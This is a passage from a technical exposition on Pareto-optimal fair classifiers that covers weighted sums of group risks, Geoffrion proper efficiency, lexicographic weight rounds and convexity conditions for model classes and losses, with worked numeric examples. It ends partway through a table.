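Some of the w_ab may be zero, but group a's own risk has a coefficient of exactly 1. Repeating this for every group gives k expressions. Since h* minimises each of them, it also minimises their total. In the total, each group's risk has a coefficient of at least 1, because its own expression contributes 1 and the others contribute zero or more. Dividing by the sum of the coefficients gives positive weights that add up to 1.

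At p = 0.35 in the running example, with M = 3, the steps look like this:

- For group 2 the two quantities are r_2 and r_2 + 3r_1. Since p = 0.35 minimises 3r_1 + r_2, all the weight can go on the second quantity.
- For group 1 they are r_1 and r_1 + 3r_2. Weights of 8/9 and 1/9 give r_1 + r_2/3, which is a third of 3r_1 + r_2, so p = 0.35 minimises it as well.
- The total is 4r_1 + (4/3)r_2. Dividing by 16/3 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the same pair as before.

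The proof also shows that a bound on the trade-offs gives a positive lower bound on the weights. Each of the k expressions has coefficients that add up to at most 1 + M, so the total is at most k(1 + M), and every group's weight is at least 1/(k(1 + M)). For p = 0.35 this lower bound is 1/8, and the smaller of the two weights is 1/4. Theorem 1 gives the other direction, deriving a bound on the trade-offs from a lower bound on the weights.

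Without convexity, a weaker result holds when the group risks are differentiable functions of unconstrained parameters, such as those of a neural network. Geoffrion shows that for every properly efficient setting of the parameters, there are positive weights that make the gradient of the weighted sum zero at that setting. Gradient descent on that sum would not move from there, but the point can be a saddle point or even a maximum, so the properly efficient classifier need not minimise the weighted sum.

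### The ends of the front

Raising p from 0.2 to 0.2 + e lowers group 2's risk by 1.2e − e² and raises group 1's by e², so group 2's risk falls by 1.2/e − 1 for each unit that group 1's rises.

| step e | fall in r_2 | rise in r_1 | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.0119 | 0.0001 | 119 |
| 0.001 | 0.001199 | 0.000001 | 1,199 |

No M is large enough for every step, so p = 0.2 is Pareto-optimal but not properly efficient. The same holds for p = 0.8 with the groups swapped. For p strictly between 0.2 and 0.8, the largest ratio is the greater of (0.8 − p)/(p − 0.2) and its inverse, which is 59 at p = 0.21 and 599 at p = 0.201. This ratio is finite for each such p, so all these predictions are properly efficient. They are exactly the values that the formula p = 0.2μ_1 + 0.8μ_2 gives for positive weights. The two ends are limits of properly efficient predictions.

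M is finite but grows without limit towards the ends, so the distinction between proper and improper is of little practical help near them. A developer who finds M = 599 unacceptable has the same reason to avoid p = 0.201 as p = 0.2. Training makes this worse because it delivers only approximate solutions. *On a Practical Notion of Geoffrion Proper Optimality in Multicriteria Optimization* shows that solutions satisfying an approximate version of Geoffrion's condition can converge to solutions with unbounded trade-offs, and proposes a stricter version to reduce the problem. Setting the largest acceptable M in advance is a simpler precaution.

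The ends are improper here because the front curves until it is parallel to an axis. A front with straight edges may never become parallel to one. In the earlier example, a developer chose at random among classifiers with risk vectors A = (0.1, 0.4), B = (0.2, 0.2) and C = (0.4, 0.1). A is at one end of the front, but the best trade from A is to B, which lowers group 2's risk by 0.2 and raises group 1's by 0.1. So M = 2 is a large enough bound at A, and positive weights such as 0.8 and 0.2 select A. More generally, *Proper Efficiency and the Linear Vector Maximum Problem* shows that every efficient solution is properly efficient when the problem is linear.

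Discarding the improper points requires a small ethical assumption, that no group's risk matters infinitely more than another's. Kuhn and Tucker said only that taking the trade would "usually" be natural, and Geoffrion assumes that the decision-maker's desire for the improving criterion is not yet satisfied. A person who gives one group absolute priority would reject that assumption, and so would a Rawlsian in some cases. Suppose group 2's outcome rate is 0.4 instead of 0.8, so that its risk is 0.24 + (p − 0.4)², while group 1's stays at 0.16 + (p − 0.2)². At p = 0.4 the risks are 0.20 for group 1 and 0.24 for group 2. No prediction can bring group 2's risk below 0.24, so p = 0.4 is the minimax choice, and it is also an end of the front. Lowering p to 0.39 would lower group 1's risk by 0.0039 and raise group 2's by 0.0001, a ratio of 39, and smaller steps would give even higher ratios. The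 Rawlsian rejects all of these trades because they harm the group that is already worse off.

### The missing word in a theorem about fair classifiers

Theorem 2 also shows the error in the theorem of Martinez and colleagues. They claim that positive weights exist for every Pareto-optimal classifier, which is false at p = 0.2. They took this claim directly from Geoffrion but left out the word "properly".

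The same failure can occur when predictions don't have to be constant. Suppose the class is unrestricted and two groups have different outcome rates at some x that occurs in both. Consider the classifier that predicts group 1's rate wherever group 1 occurs and group 2's rate everywhere else. It gives group 1 its lowest possible risk and, among classifiers that do so, gives group 2 the lowest risk. It is therefore Pareto-optimal, but no positive weights produce it, because the weighted-sum solution predicts a weighted average of the two groups' rates at x, and any positive weight on group 2 moves that average away from group 1's rate.

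The gap matters for the minimax classifier, which is the paper's subject. The paper's opening illustration has two groups with normally distributed features, and its minimax classifier leaves their risks unequal. In a convex problem with two groups, this can happen only if the worse-off group's risk is already as low as the class allows. Otherwise, averaging in a little of a classifier with lower risk for that group would lower the worst risk. The minimax classifier in the illustration is therefore at an end of the Pareto front. Because normal distributions overlap everywhere, the paper's formula for the unrestricted class implies that positive weights can approach this classifier but never produce it.

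The theorem is easy to repair. If it allows zero weights, the supporting-hyperplane argument proves it, though a solution with zero weights may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. Martinez and colleagues already use weight vectors with zeros in a later theorem, the one behind their algorithm for finding the minimax classifier, so allowing them here doesn't affect the algorithm. Alternatively, the theorem can keep positive weights if it is restricted to properly Pareto-optimal classifiers, but then it no longer covers minimax classifiers such as the one in the illustration.

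Tanji and colleagues state the converse without the error. They write that if the group losses are convex and at least one is strictly convex, every Pareto-efficient model belongs to the closure of the set of weighted-sum solutions, which consists of those solutions and their limits. In the running example, the closure adds the two ends to the predictions that positive weights select.

The weights can be zero, and one baseline in the experiments trains on a single group. If zero weights are allowed, convexity already ensures that every Pareto-optimal model minimizes some weighted sum of the group risks, so the closure is needed only if the weights must be positive.

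The other half of the same proposition is that any solution of the weighted-sum problem is Pareto-efficient for any weights in that range. This can fail when a weight is zero, as it does for the group-aware classifier with weights (1, 0). Tanji and colleagues avoid this in their experiments because each model's loss includes a penalty on the squared size of its parameters, which gives the weighted sum only one minimiser. That minimiser is Pareto-efficient even if some weights are zero. With two groups and smooth losses, though, training on one group alone will usually lead to an improper model, because that group's loss is flat at its minimum while the other group's loss is not flat there, as at p = 0.2.

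### Later definitions of properness

Geoffrion's definition compares one criterion with another, so it applies only when "better" means at least as good on every criterion. Other orders use a cone, a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members, to define which changes count as improvements. Borwein in 1977, Benson in 1979 and Henig in 1982 each extended proper efficiency to such orders. For group risks, the cone is the ordinary one, the set of changes that raise no group's risk, and the extensions change very little.

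*Proper Efficiency and Cone Efficiency* (Weidner, 2017) presents Benson's version of proper efficiency in terms of rays from the classifier's risk vector r* through each vector in the upper risk set, together with the limits of these rays. The classifier is proper if none of these directions lowers some group's risk without raising another's. At p = 0.2, moving to 0.2 + e changes the risk vector by (e², −1.2e + e²). As e shrinks, the ray through the new point turns towards straight down, so the limit is a direction that lowers group 2's risk without changing group 1's. At p = 0.35, every ray stays on or above the line through r* with slope −3, so there is no such direction.

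In Henig's version, a classifier is proper if it remains undominated even when some changes that slightly harm a group also count as improvements. Weidner gives an equivalent condition in which a switch counts as an improvement if some group's gain is more than K times every other group's loss. A classifier is properly efficient in Geoffrion's sense exactly when, for some K, no switch away from it is an improvement. With K = 100, switching from p = 0.2 to p = 0.21 is an improvement, since the ratio of gain to loss is 119. With K = 1,000, switching from p = 0.2 to p = 0.201 is an improvement. At p = 0.35, no switch is an improvement with K = 3.

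With three or more groups, two successive improvements of this loose kind may not add up to an improvement. Henig's definition avoids this by requiring the cone to be convex. Weidner shows that for the ordinary order the definitions of Geoffrion, Benson and Henig have the same solutions, so the difference doesn't affect which classifiers are proper.

Borwein's version is the exception. It resembles Benson's, but it uses only the directions from which vectors in the upper risk set approach r*, ignoring those that appear only far away. The survey *On the notion of proper efficiency in vector optimization* records that every solution that is proper in Benson's sense is also proper in Borwein's. Huong, Wen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Proper Efficiency in Linear Fractional Vector Optimization via Benson's Characterization* that the converse can fail even for the ordinary order.

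In one of Weidner's examples, two criteria, both to be minimised, can take the values (−t, −1/t) for any t > 0. Near (−1, −1), improving one criterion worsens the other by about the same amount, so the point is proper in Borwein's sense. But moving to t = 100 improves the first criterion by 99 and worsens the second by only 0.99, and the ratio of gain to loss grows without bound as t increases. The point is therefore not proper in Geoffrion's or Benson's sense. The problem has Pareto-optimal points, but none is properly efficient in Geoffrion's sense.

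The example needs a criterion that can improve without limit, but the usual losses cannot fall below zero. A group's risk can then fall by at most its present value, so the ratio can grow without limit only if the increases in the other groups' risks shrink towards zero. In that case the upper risk set also contains vectors close to r* that offer the same kind of trade, and Borwein's test detects them. All four definitions therefore agree for group risks under squared error, log loss or the right-or-wrong loss, with or without convexity. Huong and colleagues note that Benson's definition is sometimes easier to check than Geoffrion's.

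## Pareto-optimal classifiers that strictly positive weights miss

In the running example, positive weights miss p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 but come arbitrarily close to both. Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that positive-weight solutions can approach every Pareto-optimal vector in a closed convex set. With three or more groups, though, these solutions can also converge to a vector that is not Pareto-optimal, so adding their limits can give more than the Pareto front.

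### Every Pareto-optimal vector is a limit

Suppose that the upper risk set U is convex and closed (it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members). Then every Pareto-optimal risk vector r* is the limit of a sequence of vectors, each of which solves the weighted-sum problem for some positive weights.

The original result covered bounded sets, but an upper risk set is never bounded, because it contains vectors with arbitrarily large risks. Peleg (1972), in *Topological properties of the efficient point set*, gives a new proof for closed convex sets in general. Bitran and Magnanti (1977), in *The Structure of Admissible Points with Respect to Cone Dominance*, also do not require boundedness, and their proof is easy to restate in terms of group risks.

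Imagine a game between a planner, who picks a vector u from U, and a critic, who picks weights μ and must give every group at least some small amount ε. The critic wants the sum of μ_a (u_a − r*_a) to be large, and the planner wants it to be small. By a minimax theorem the game has an equilibrium, a choice u_ε by the planner and a choice μ_ε by the critic that neither can improve on alone. (U is unbounded, but the planner never wants very large risks, since every group has a weight of at least ε.)

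The planner cannot improve, so u_ε minimises the weighted sum over U for the weights μ_ε, which are all positive. The planner could have picked r*, which gives a sum of 0, so the sum at the equilibrium is at most 0. The critic cannot improve either, so the sum of μ_a (u_ε,a − r*_a) is at most 0 for every μ that the critic may choose.

Now let ε shrink to 0. The critic can always choose equal weights, so the entries of u_ε never sum to more than those of r*. Risks cannot be negative, so the vectors u_ε are bounded and have a limit point u_0, which belongs to U because U is closed. In the limit, the inequality holds for all nonnegative weights, including those concentrated on one group, so u_0 is at most r* in every entry. Since r* is Pareto-optimal, u_0 = r*.

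If U is not closed, strictly positive weights can miss a Pareto-optimal classifier even when U is convex. Suppose a class contains one classifier with risks (0.1, 0.5), and its other members produce every vector with both risks above 0.1 and at most 1. Then U is convex, and (0.1, 0.5) is the only Pareto-optimal vector, because any other can be improved for both groups. But no classifier minimizes a weighted sum with positive weights, because the risks can get arbitrarily close to (0.1, 0.1) without reaching it. Han and colleagues give conditions that rule this out. For a parametric model, it is enough that the parameters range over a closed, bounded and convex set and that the loss is convex and continuous in them. The loss must also stay below some function with a finite average in every group. Logistic regression with no limit on its coefficients can violate these conditions, since on perfectly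 separable data larger coefficients always lower the loss.

Weidner states that if the set is closed and has at least one properly efficient vector, then the properly efficient vectors come arbitrarily close to every Pareto-optimal one, even if the set is not convex. Convexity is used in Geoffrion's theorem, which lets positive weights select all the properly efficient vectors.

Peleg also proves that the Pareto-optimal points of a closed convex set form a contractible set, meaning one that can shrink continuously to a point within itself. Such a Pareto front is therefore a single piece without holes, so there is no separate piece for a sweep over weights to miss.

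The theorem can fail when vectors have infinitely many entries. Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2024), in *ABB Theorems*, construct a convex set in a space of infinite sequences with a Pareto-optimal point that is isolated from all the others and that no positive weights support. This does not affect a neural network with billions of parameters, because a risk vector has one entry per group regardless of model size. It could matter if there were infinitely many groups, such as one for every exact age.

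### With three groups, a limit can leave the front

With two groups the converse is also true: any limit of vectors that positive weights select is Pareto-optimal. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) give a short proof in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*. Let the selected vectors r^n converge to r, passing to a subsequence if necessary so that their weights converge too. Then r solves the weighted-sum problem for the limiting weights. If both of these are positive, r is Pareto-optimal. Otherwise they are, say, (1, 0), so r_1 is the lowest risk that group 1 can have. If r were not Pareto-optimal, there would be a vector v with v_1 = r_1 and v_2 < r_2. Each r^n is Pareto-optimal and no better than v for group 1, so it must be at least as good as v for group 2. Then r^n_2 ≤ v_2 < r_2 for every n, which contradicts the convergence of r^n to r.

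The last step fails with three groups, because r^n can be worse than v for group 3 and escape domination by being slightly better for group 2. Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell already had an example of this. Here is a version for risks. A developer can choose at random, with any fixed probabilities, among classifiers with the risk vectors

q(t) = (1 − cos t, 1 − sin t, 1), for t from 0 to π/2,

and one more classifier with risk vector V = (0, 1, 0). The attainable risk set is the convex hull of all these points. It is closed, bounded and convex. Every q(t) fails group 3 completely and trades group 1 against group 2 along a quarter circle. V is perfect for groups 1 and 3 and fails group 2 completely.

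Take weights proportional to (cos t, sin t, c), with t strictly between 0 and π/2 and c positive. The weighted sum at another point q(s) of the arc is

cos t (1 − cos s) + sin t (1 − sin s) + c = cos t + sin t + c − cos(t − s),

which is smallest at s = t, where it equals cos t + sin t + c − 1. At V the weighted sum is sin t. So q(t) beats V whenever c is below 1 − cos t, and it is then the only solution. The table uses a c halfway between 0 and that limit and scales the weights to sum to 1.

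| t | weights | selected risk vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.619, 0.338, 0.043) | (0.1224, 0.5206, 1) |
| 0.1 | (0.907, 0.091, 0.0023) | (0.0050, 0.9002, 1) |
| 0.01 | (0.990, 0.0099, 0.000025) | (0.00005, 0.9900, 1) |

As t goes to 0, the selected vectors converge to (0, 1, 1). V dominates this limit because it lowers group 3's risk from 1 to 0 and leaves the other groups' risks unchanged.

This happens because group 3's weight approaches 0 much faster than group 2's. For small t, group 2's weight is about t and group 3's is below t²/2, so a tiny reduction in group 2's risk outweighs complete failure on group 3. Every vector along the way is Pareto-optimal, but only barely. Switching from q(0.01) to V would raise group 2's risk by about 0.01, leave group 1 no worse off, and lower group 3's risk by 1, so the trade-off bound M at q(0.01) is at least 100.

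If the arc ends at t = 1 instead of π/2, positive weights select exactly the Pareto-optimal vectors, but taking limits adds (0, 1, 1), which is dominated. Che, Kim and colleagues (2024) note this about their own version of the example in their *Supplement to "'Near' Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima"*. Tanji and colleagues write that every Pareto-efficient model lies in the closure of the weighted-sum solutions, but the converse can fail, because with three or more groups the closure may also contain models that are not Pareto-efficient.

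With the full arc, the straight edge from V to q(π/2) = (1, 0, 1) consists of the vectors (λ, 1 − λ, λ). All of them are Pareto-optimal, but positive weights select only V. Any weights that select another vector on the edge must also select q(π/2). Moving back along the arc from q(π/2) by a small step e lowers group 1's risk by about e and raises group 2's by only about e²/2, so for any positive weight on group 1, a small enough step lowers the weighted sum. Positive weights therefore miss every vector on the edge except V, whereas with two groups they miss at most the two ends of the front.

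### Weights in rounds

Nonnegative weights can select classifiers that are not Pareto-optimal, and strictly positive weights can miss some that are. Adding the limits of the classifiers that positive weights select can again include some that are not Pareto-optimal. *"Near" weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (*Econometrica*, 2024) gives an exact characterization by applying several sets of weights one after another.

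The first round minimises a weighted sum of the group risks, with nonnegative weights, over the whole set. Each later round minimises a new weighted sum over the minimisers from the round before. Each new sum must give positive weight to every group that had it in the previous round and to at least one new group, so there are at most k rounds. The last round must give positive weight to all groups. The theorem is that a vector in a closed convex set is Pareto-optimal if and only if it is a minimiser in every round for some such sequence of weights.

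One half of the proof, that any r surviving all the rounds is Pareto-optimal, holds for any set. Suppose r survives all the rounds but some v in the set dominates it. In every round v's weighted sum is no larger than r's, so v survives as long as r does. In the last round every weight is positive, so v's sum is strictly smaller and r could not have survived.

For the other half, start with a Pareto-optimal r*. The supporting hyperplane from the earlier proof supplies the weights for round 1, and the vectors of U that minimise this sum form a flat piece of U's boundary. If r* is on the rim of that piece, another hyperplane touches the piece at r* and cuts it down to a smaller one. Each cut reduces the dimension, so the process ends after at most k rounds, with r* in the interior of the last piece. (A single point counts as its own interior.)

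The new hyperplane might have a negative weight for a group that had a positive weight in an earlier round. Che and colleagues fix this by adding a large multiple of the previous round's weights. This doesn't change which vectors minimize the new sum, because all the remaining vectors have the same sum under the previous weights. A group that has not yet had a positive weight cannot get a negative one, because one can raise its risk without leaving the piece. By the last round, every group has had a positive weight. When r* is in the interior of the last piece, every vector in that piece is Pareto-optimal. If some group had never had a positive weight, one could raise its risk alone and get a vector in the piece that is not Pareto-optimal.

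In the three-group example, weights (1, 0, 0) in round 1 leave the edge from (0, 1, 1) to V. Any positive weights in round 2 then pick V, which rules out the bad limit. The two rounds also recover the edge from V to q(π/2), which positive weights alone miss. Weights (0, 1/2, 1/2) in round 1 leave exactly this edge, and weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) in round 2 give all of its vectors a weighted sum of 1/2, so they all survive. If round 2 counted only the new group, weights (1, 0, 0) would eliminate everything on this edge except V.

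One can also describe the rounds as a single weighted sum in which some weights are infinitely smaller than others. If the rounds use weights μ^1, μ^2 and μ^3, the single weights are μ^1 + ε μ^2 + ε² μ^3, where ε is an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. (Mathematicians have a consistent arithmetic for these, the hyperreal numbers.)

Using infinitesimal weights differs from taking the limit of ordinary weights, which failed above. For any small ordinary number e, the weights (1, e, e²/4) select a q(t) with t close to e, so group 3's risk is 1. If e is an infinitesimal, no q(t) with t > 0 can be optimal, because group 1's risk there is an ordinary positive number and no infinitesimal gain can offset it. That leaves the vectors with r_1 = 0, and V is the best of those.

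### A front with a flat end

Change the running example so that half of group 2 has a feature value that never occurs in group 1, while the other half looks just like group 1. Group 2's outcome rate is 0.8 in both halves. The classifier now has two numbers to set, a prediction p for the people who could belong to either group and a prediction q for those who must belong to group 2:

r_1 = 0.16 + (p − 0.2)²

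r_2 = 0.16 + ½(p − 0.8)² + ½(q − 0.8)².

With weights (1, 0), the solutions have p = 0.2 and any q. Their risk vectors form a vertical edge from (0.16, 0.34), where q = 0.8, up to (0.16, 0.66), where q = 0. Only the bottom point of the edge is Pareto-optimal. Strictly positive weights never select it, because any positive weight on group 2 pulls p above 0.2. Minimizing in two rounds does select it. The first round uses weights (1, 0), and the second uses any strictly positive weights to choose among the first round's solutions, which sets q = 0.8.

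Economists call the procedure serial dictatorship when each round adds only one group, as here. Group 1 gets whatever is best for it, and group 2 chooses among what is left. *"Near" weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* mentions its use in assigning school places, campus housing and human organs.

In software, round 2 becomes a constrained problem: minimise r_2 subject to r_1 being no higher than its minimum plus some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, p can rise to 0.21, which lowers group 2's risk from 0.340 to about 0.334, a drop sixty times the tolerance. A developer who wants the exact end of the front therefore has to solve round 1 very accurately. If the difference doesn't matter, positive weights would do just as well.

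Anyone who wants the exact end is giving group 1 absolute priority. An ordinary weighted sum with positive weights ranks risk vectors continuously, so if one vector is better than another, it remains better after any small enough change to its entries. Ranking by rounds lacks this property. With group 1 first and group 2 second, (0.16, 0.52) is better than (0.16, 0.53), but the slightest increase in its first entry makes it worse. The 2024 paper proves that rankings by rounds result from weakening the continuity axiom, so that a ranking has to withstand small changes in some one group's risk but not in every group's.

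### When one round is enough

Positive weights sometimes recover every Pareto-optimal classifier. Che and colleagues give the condition for this when the set is closed and convex. Every Pareto-optimal vector must lie in a flat piece of the upper risk set's boundary (possibly a single point) that contains only Pareto-optimal vectors and is exactly where some supporting hyperplane meets the set. The endpoint (0.16, 0.52) of the front in the original running example fails this condition because its only supporting line is vertical and also touches the whole ray above it.

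The condition always holds if the upper risk set is a polyhedron, which has only flat sides. This covers a developer who chooses at random among a finite list of classifiers, such as A, B and C in the earlier example.

The other easy case is when every group's risk is strictly convex, meaning that the average of two different classifiers always has a risk strictly below the average of their two risks. A weighted sum with nonnegative weights then has only one minimiser, which is therefore Pareto-optimal even when some weights are zero. Every weakly Pareto-optimal classifier is then also Pareto-optimal, by the averaging argument of Han and colleagues. Convexity ensures that every Pareto-optimal classifier minimises some weighted sum with nonnegative weights, so a single round of minimising such sums recovers the Pareto front exactly.

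Two earlier difficulties also disappear. Limits of positive-weight solutions are always solutions for some nonnegative weights, so they are now Pareto-optimal for any number of groups. The front has no straight edges, because averaging the classifiers at the two ends of an edge would give a classifier strictly better than the edge's midpoint.

Che and colleagues state the result for strictly convex sets, whose boundaries contain no straight segments. Upper risk sets are rarely strictly convex, because their boundary usually continues straight up or straight to the right where the front ends. The strict convexity assumption therefore has to be about the risks instead.

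As the group-aware classifier showed, a strictly convex loss such as squared error does not guarantee strictly convex group risks, because a group's risk does not depend on predictions for inputs where that group never appears. In the example with the flat end, r_1 does not involve q, so two classifiers that differ only in q have the same risk for group 1, and so does their average. With an unrestricted class and squared error, the group risks are strictly convex only if every group has positive probability at every input that occurs.

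Linear regression has a similar problem. In the model that Han and colleagues use, a group's risk is its noise plus (θ − β_a)ᵀ Σ_a (θ − β_a), where θ holds the coefficients of the shared model, β_a the best coefficients for group a, and Σ_a the covariance matrix of the group's features. The risk is strictly convex in θ only if Σ_a is invertible. Suppose one feature is the number of past pregnancies, which is zero for every man. That feature's coefficient doesn't affect the men's risk, so training on men alone may return any value for it, including one that makes the women's risk very high.

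Che and colleagues give an economic example with the same structure. Person 1 has no use for one of two goods, so some of the allocations that are best for person 1 waste part of that good.

Adding a small penalty on the size of the parameters restores uniqueness, but it can select a classifier that is not Pareto-optimal for the group risks. In the flat-end example, training for group 1 alone with a tiny penalty on p² + q² gives a unique solution with p just below 0.2 and q = 0, so group 2's risk is about 0.66. This classifier is Pareto-optimal if the penalty counts as part of each group's risk. It is far from Pareto-optimal for the risks themselves, because setting q to 0.8 would almost halve group 2's risk without raising group 1's.

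The table lists the exact statements for nonnegative losses. A vector is "selected" if it solves the weighted-sum problem for some weights of the given kind.

| Assumption | Weights | Vectors selected |
|---|---|---|
| none | positive | only properly Pareto-optimal ones, perhaps not all |
| none | nonnegative | only weakly Pareto-optimal ones, perhaps not all |
| U convex | positive | exactly the properly Pareto-optimal ones |
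| U convex | nonnegative | exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal ones |
| U closed and convex | positive, plus limits | all Pareto-optimal ones; with three or more groups, sometimes dominated ones too |
| U closed and convex | nonnegative, in rounds | exactly the Pareto-optimal ones |
| U a polyhedron | positive | exactly the Pareto-optimal ones |
| convex class, every group risk strictly convex | nonnegative | exactly the Pareto-optimal ones |

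## Which model classes and losses satisfy the convexity condition

Most of the theorems so far assume that the upper risk set U is convex. This holds for a class H exactly when, for any two classifiers in H and any point on the segment between their risk vectors, H contains a classifier that does at least as well as that point for every group. The earlier proof found such a classifier by averaging the two classifiers' predictions, but averaging their parameters, such as regression coefficients, can also work. Either method is enough to show that U is convex, and for some models only one of them works.

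Han and colleagues prove their results under either of two assumptions. The first is that the model class is convex and the loss is a convex function of the prediction. The second is that the parameter set is convex and the loss is a convex function of the parameters, in which case averaging two members' predictions need not give another member of the class.

### Averaging predictions

Squared error is convex in the prediction, and so is the Brier score, which is a sum of squared errors. Cross-entropy, also called log loss, is −log p if the outcome happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not, where p is the predicted probability. Its second derivative, 1/p² or 1/(1 − p)², is positive, so it is convex too. A group risk is an average of such losses, and averaging preserves convexity. The zero-one loss is not convex, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the prediction crosses the threshold.

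Many familiar classes are closed under averaging predictions, including the class of all predictors and the class of constant predictions in the running example. Linear models are too, since the average of two linear functions is the linear function with the averaged coefficients. The same is true of weighted sums of any fixed list of functions, such as splines or wavelets. Han and colleagues add two classes that have no fixed list of parameters. One contains the bounded functions that change no faster than a set rate as the input changes. The other contains all functions whose norm, a measure of size and roughness defined by a kernel, is at most some R. The average of two functions is never steeper than the steeper of the two, and its norm is at most R if both of theirs are.

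Decision trees with a fixed number of leaves fail the convexity condition. Suppose one tree splits applicants at an income of 20,000 and another at 40,000, each with two leaves. Their average generally makes three different predictions, so it needs three leaves. Any class becomes convex if we add all weighted averages of its members, as ensemble methods do with trees. The larger class may have a better Pareto front, so a tree that is Pareto-optimal among single trees may not be Pareto-optimal among ensembles.

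### Logistic regression

Logistic regression computes a score z = θ·x, the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient, and predicts the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Martinez and colleagues use it in their experiments to make the comparison with other methods fair, but they note that logistic regression models do not form a convex class.

Logistic regression's predictions do not form a convex set. With a single feature x, a coefficient of 0 gives a prediction of 0.5 for everyone, and a coefficient of 1 gives predictions that rise from 0 to 1 as x increases. The average of the two rises from 0.25 to 0.75. No logistic regression produces this average, because its predictions are constant if the coefficient is zero and cover the whole range from 0 to 1 otherwise.

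Averaging the coefficients works, provided that the loss is cross-entropy. In terms of the score, cross-entropy is

log(1 + e^z) − yz,

and its second derivative is p(1 − p), which is positive. The score is linear in the coefficients, so every group's risk is convex in them. Consider a person with outcome 1 who gets a score of −2 from one model and 2 from another. The losses are 2.127 and 0.127, with an average of 1.127, while the model with averaged coefficients gives a score of 0 and a loss of only 0.693.

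The theorems for convex U therefore apply to logistic regression with cross-entropy. Martinez and colleagues' version does not cover this case because it requires a convex class. Tanji and colleagues' version does, because they define the group losses directly as functions of the parameters. Treating the score, rather than the probability, as the model's output also gives the same result, since averages of linear scores are linear and cross-entropy is convex in the score.

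Squared error is convex in the probability p but not in the score z. For a person with outcome 0, the loss is p², which is convex in z only while p is below 2/3. Above that, the loss levels off because it cannot exceed 1, so it barely increases when a confidently wrong prediction becomes more confident.

This can hide Pareto-optimal classifiers from the weighted sum. Suppose that a logistic regression has one coefficient θ and no intercept. Everyone in group 1 has x = 1 and outcome 1, and everyone in group 2 has x = 3 and outcome 0. Raising θ always helps group 1 and hurts group 2, so every θ is Pareto-optimal. Under squared error the risk vectors are:

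| θ | r_1 | r_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.5 | 0.1425 | 0.6684 |
| 1 | 0.0723 | 0.9074 |
| very large | close to 0 | close to 1 |

No weights select θ = 1 or any other positive θ. For θ = 1, if μ_1 is at most 0.75, θ = 0 has a smaller weighted sum, and if μ_1 is larger, any large enough θ does. With the same model and data but cross-entropy as the loss, the weights (0.914, 0.086) select θ = 1, and every other θ also has weights that select it.

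Squared error does not always cause this problem. Suppose a logistic regression has an intercept and no features, so it predicts the same p for everyone. The group risks under squared error are still not convex in the intercept. But the model can produce any p strictly between 0 and 1, which makes it a convex class, so U is convex by the other route, and the front is the same as in the running example. *SURF*, a 2026 paper on choosing weights, calls this "hidden convexity", meaning that the losses are not convex in the original variables but become convex after a change of variables, here from the intercept to p. It proves that under a strong form of this condition, every choice of weights has a unique solution and sweeping the weights reaches the entire front.

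Models other than plain logistic regression can also have losses that are convex in their coefficients. Fallah and colleagues prove that, for two groups, the weighted-sum solutions of generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, make up exactly the Pareto front. Neural networks also qualify if the developer freezes every layer except the last, because the network is then a linear or logistic regression on fixed features. Similarly, Martinez and colleagues used features from an already trained network as input to their linear baselines.

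### When no minimiser exists

Data are separable if some θ gives a positive score to every case with outcome 1 and a negative score to every case with outcome 0. In logistic regression, scaling up such a θ always lowers the loss, so the weighted sum has no minimiser.

If the data from all groups together are separable, no classifier is Pareto-optimal, because doubling the separating coefficients lowers every group's risk. The theorem that every Pareto-optimal classifier minimises some weighted sum of group risks then holds vacuously. If only group 1's data are separable, positive weights on all groups may still give a minimiser, but the weights (1, 0) do not, and the end of the Pareto front where group 1 does best is missing.

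Small groups are most at risk of separation. If a group has no more cases than the model has features, and no case's feature vector is a linear combination of the others', some θ separates the cases whatever their outcomes are. Han and colleagues limit the coefficients, which guarantees that a minimiser exists but makes the front depend on the limit. When the data are fully separable, every point on the front has coefficients at the limit.

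### The predictor that each set of weights selects

For the class of all predictors, one can write down the solution of the weighted-sum problem. Let p(x|a) be the share of group a that has the features x, and p(y|x,a) the probability of outcome y for members of group a with those features. The weighted sum of the group risks is then a sum over x of

μ_1 p(x|1) × (expected loss of h(x) in group 1 at x) + ... + μ_k p(x|k) × (expected loss of h(x) in group k at x).

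Since nothing restricts the class, we can choose h(x) separately for each x. At a given x, the expression above is a constant times the expected loss of h(x) in a mixture of the groups, where group a's share of the mixture is proportional to μ_a p(x|a). Under both the Brier score and cross-entropy, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the true probability of each outcome. In the mixture, that is

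h(x) = [μ_1 p(x|1) p(y|x,1) + ... + μ_k p(x|k) p(y|x,k)] / [μ_1 p(x|1) + ... + μ_k p(x|k)],

which is the formula of Martinez and colleagues. It is the ordinary best predictor for an imaginary population in which group a makes up a fraction μ_a. (If every group that occurs at x has weight zero, the formula divides zero by zero and any prediction there is a solution.)

The two losses lead to the same classifier but measure its risk differently. Under the Brier score, group a's risk is its noise plus the average squared distance between p(y|x,a) and h(x), as in the running example. Under cross-entropy, the noise is the conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is given the features. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y|x,a)/h(x)) over outcomes drawn from p(y|x,a). In both cases, the weights affect only the distance.

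Here is a case with two groups and a feature that is either 0 or 1:

| | share of group 1 | outcome rate in group 1 | share of group 2 | outcome rate in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| x = 1 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, group 1 counts for 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 at x = 0, where it is common, and group 2 counts for 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. This nine-to-one ratio gives a prediction of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.22. At x = 1, where group 1 is rare, both groups count for 0.1875, so the prediction is 0.7, halfway between their rates.

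Under squared error each group has noise of 0.18. For group 1 the distance is 0.75 × 0.02² + 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0028, which gives a risk of 0.1828. The same steps give the rest of this table:

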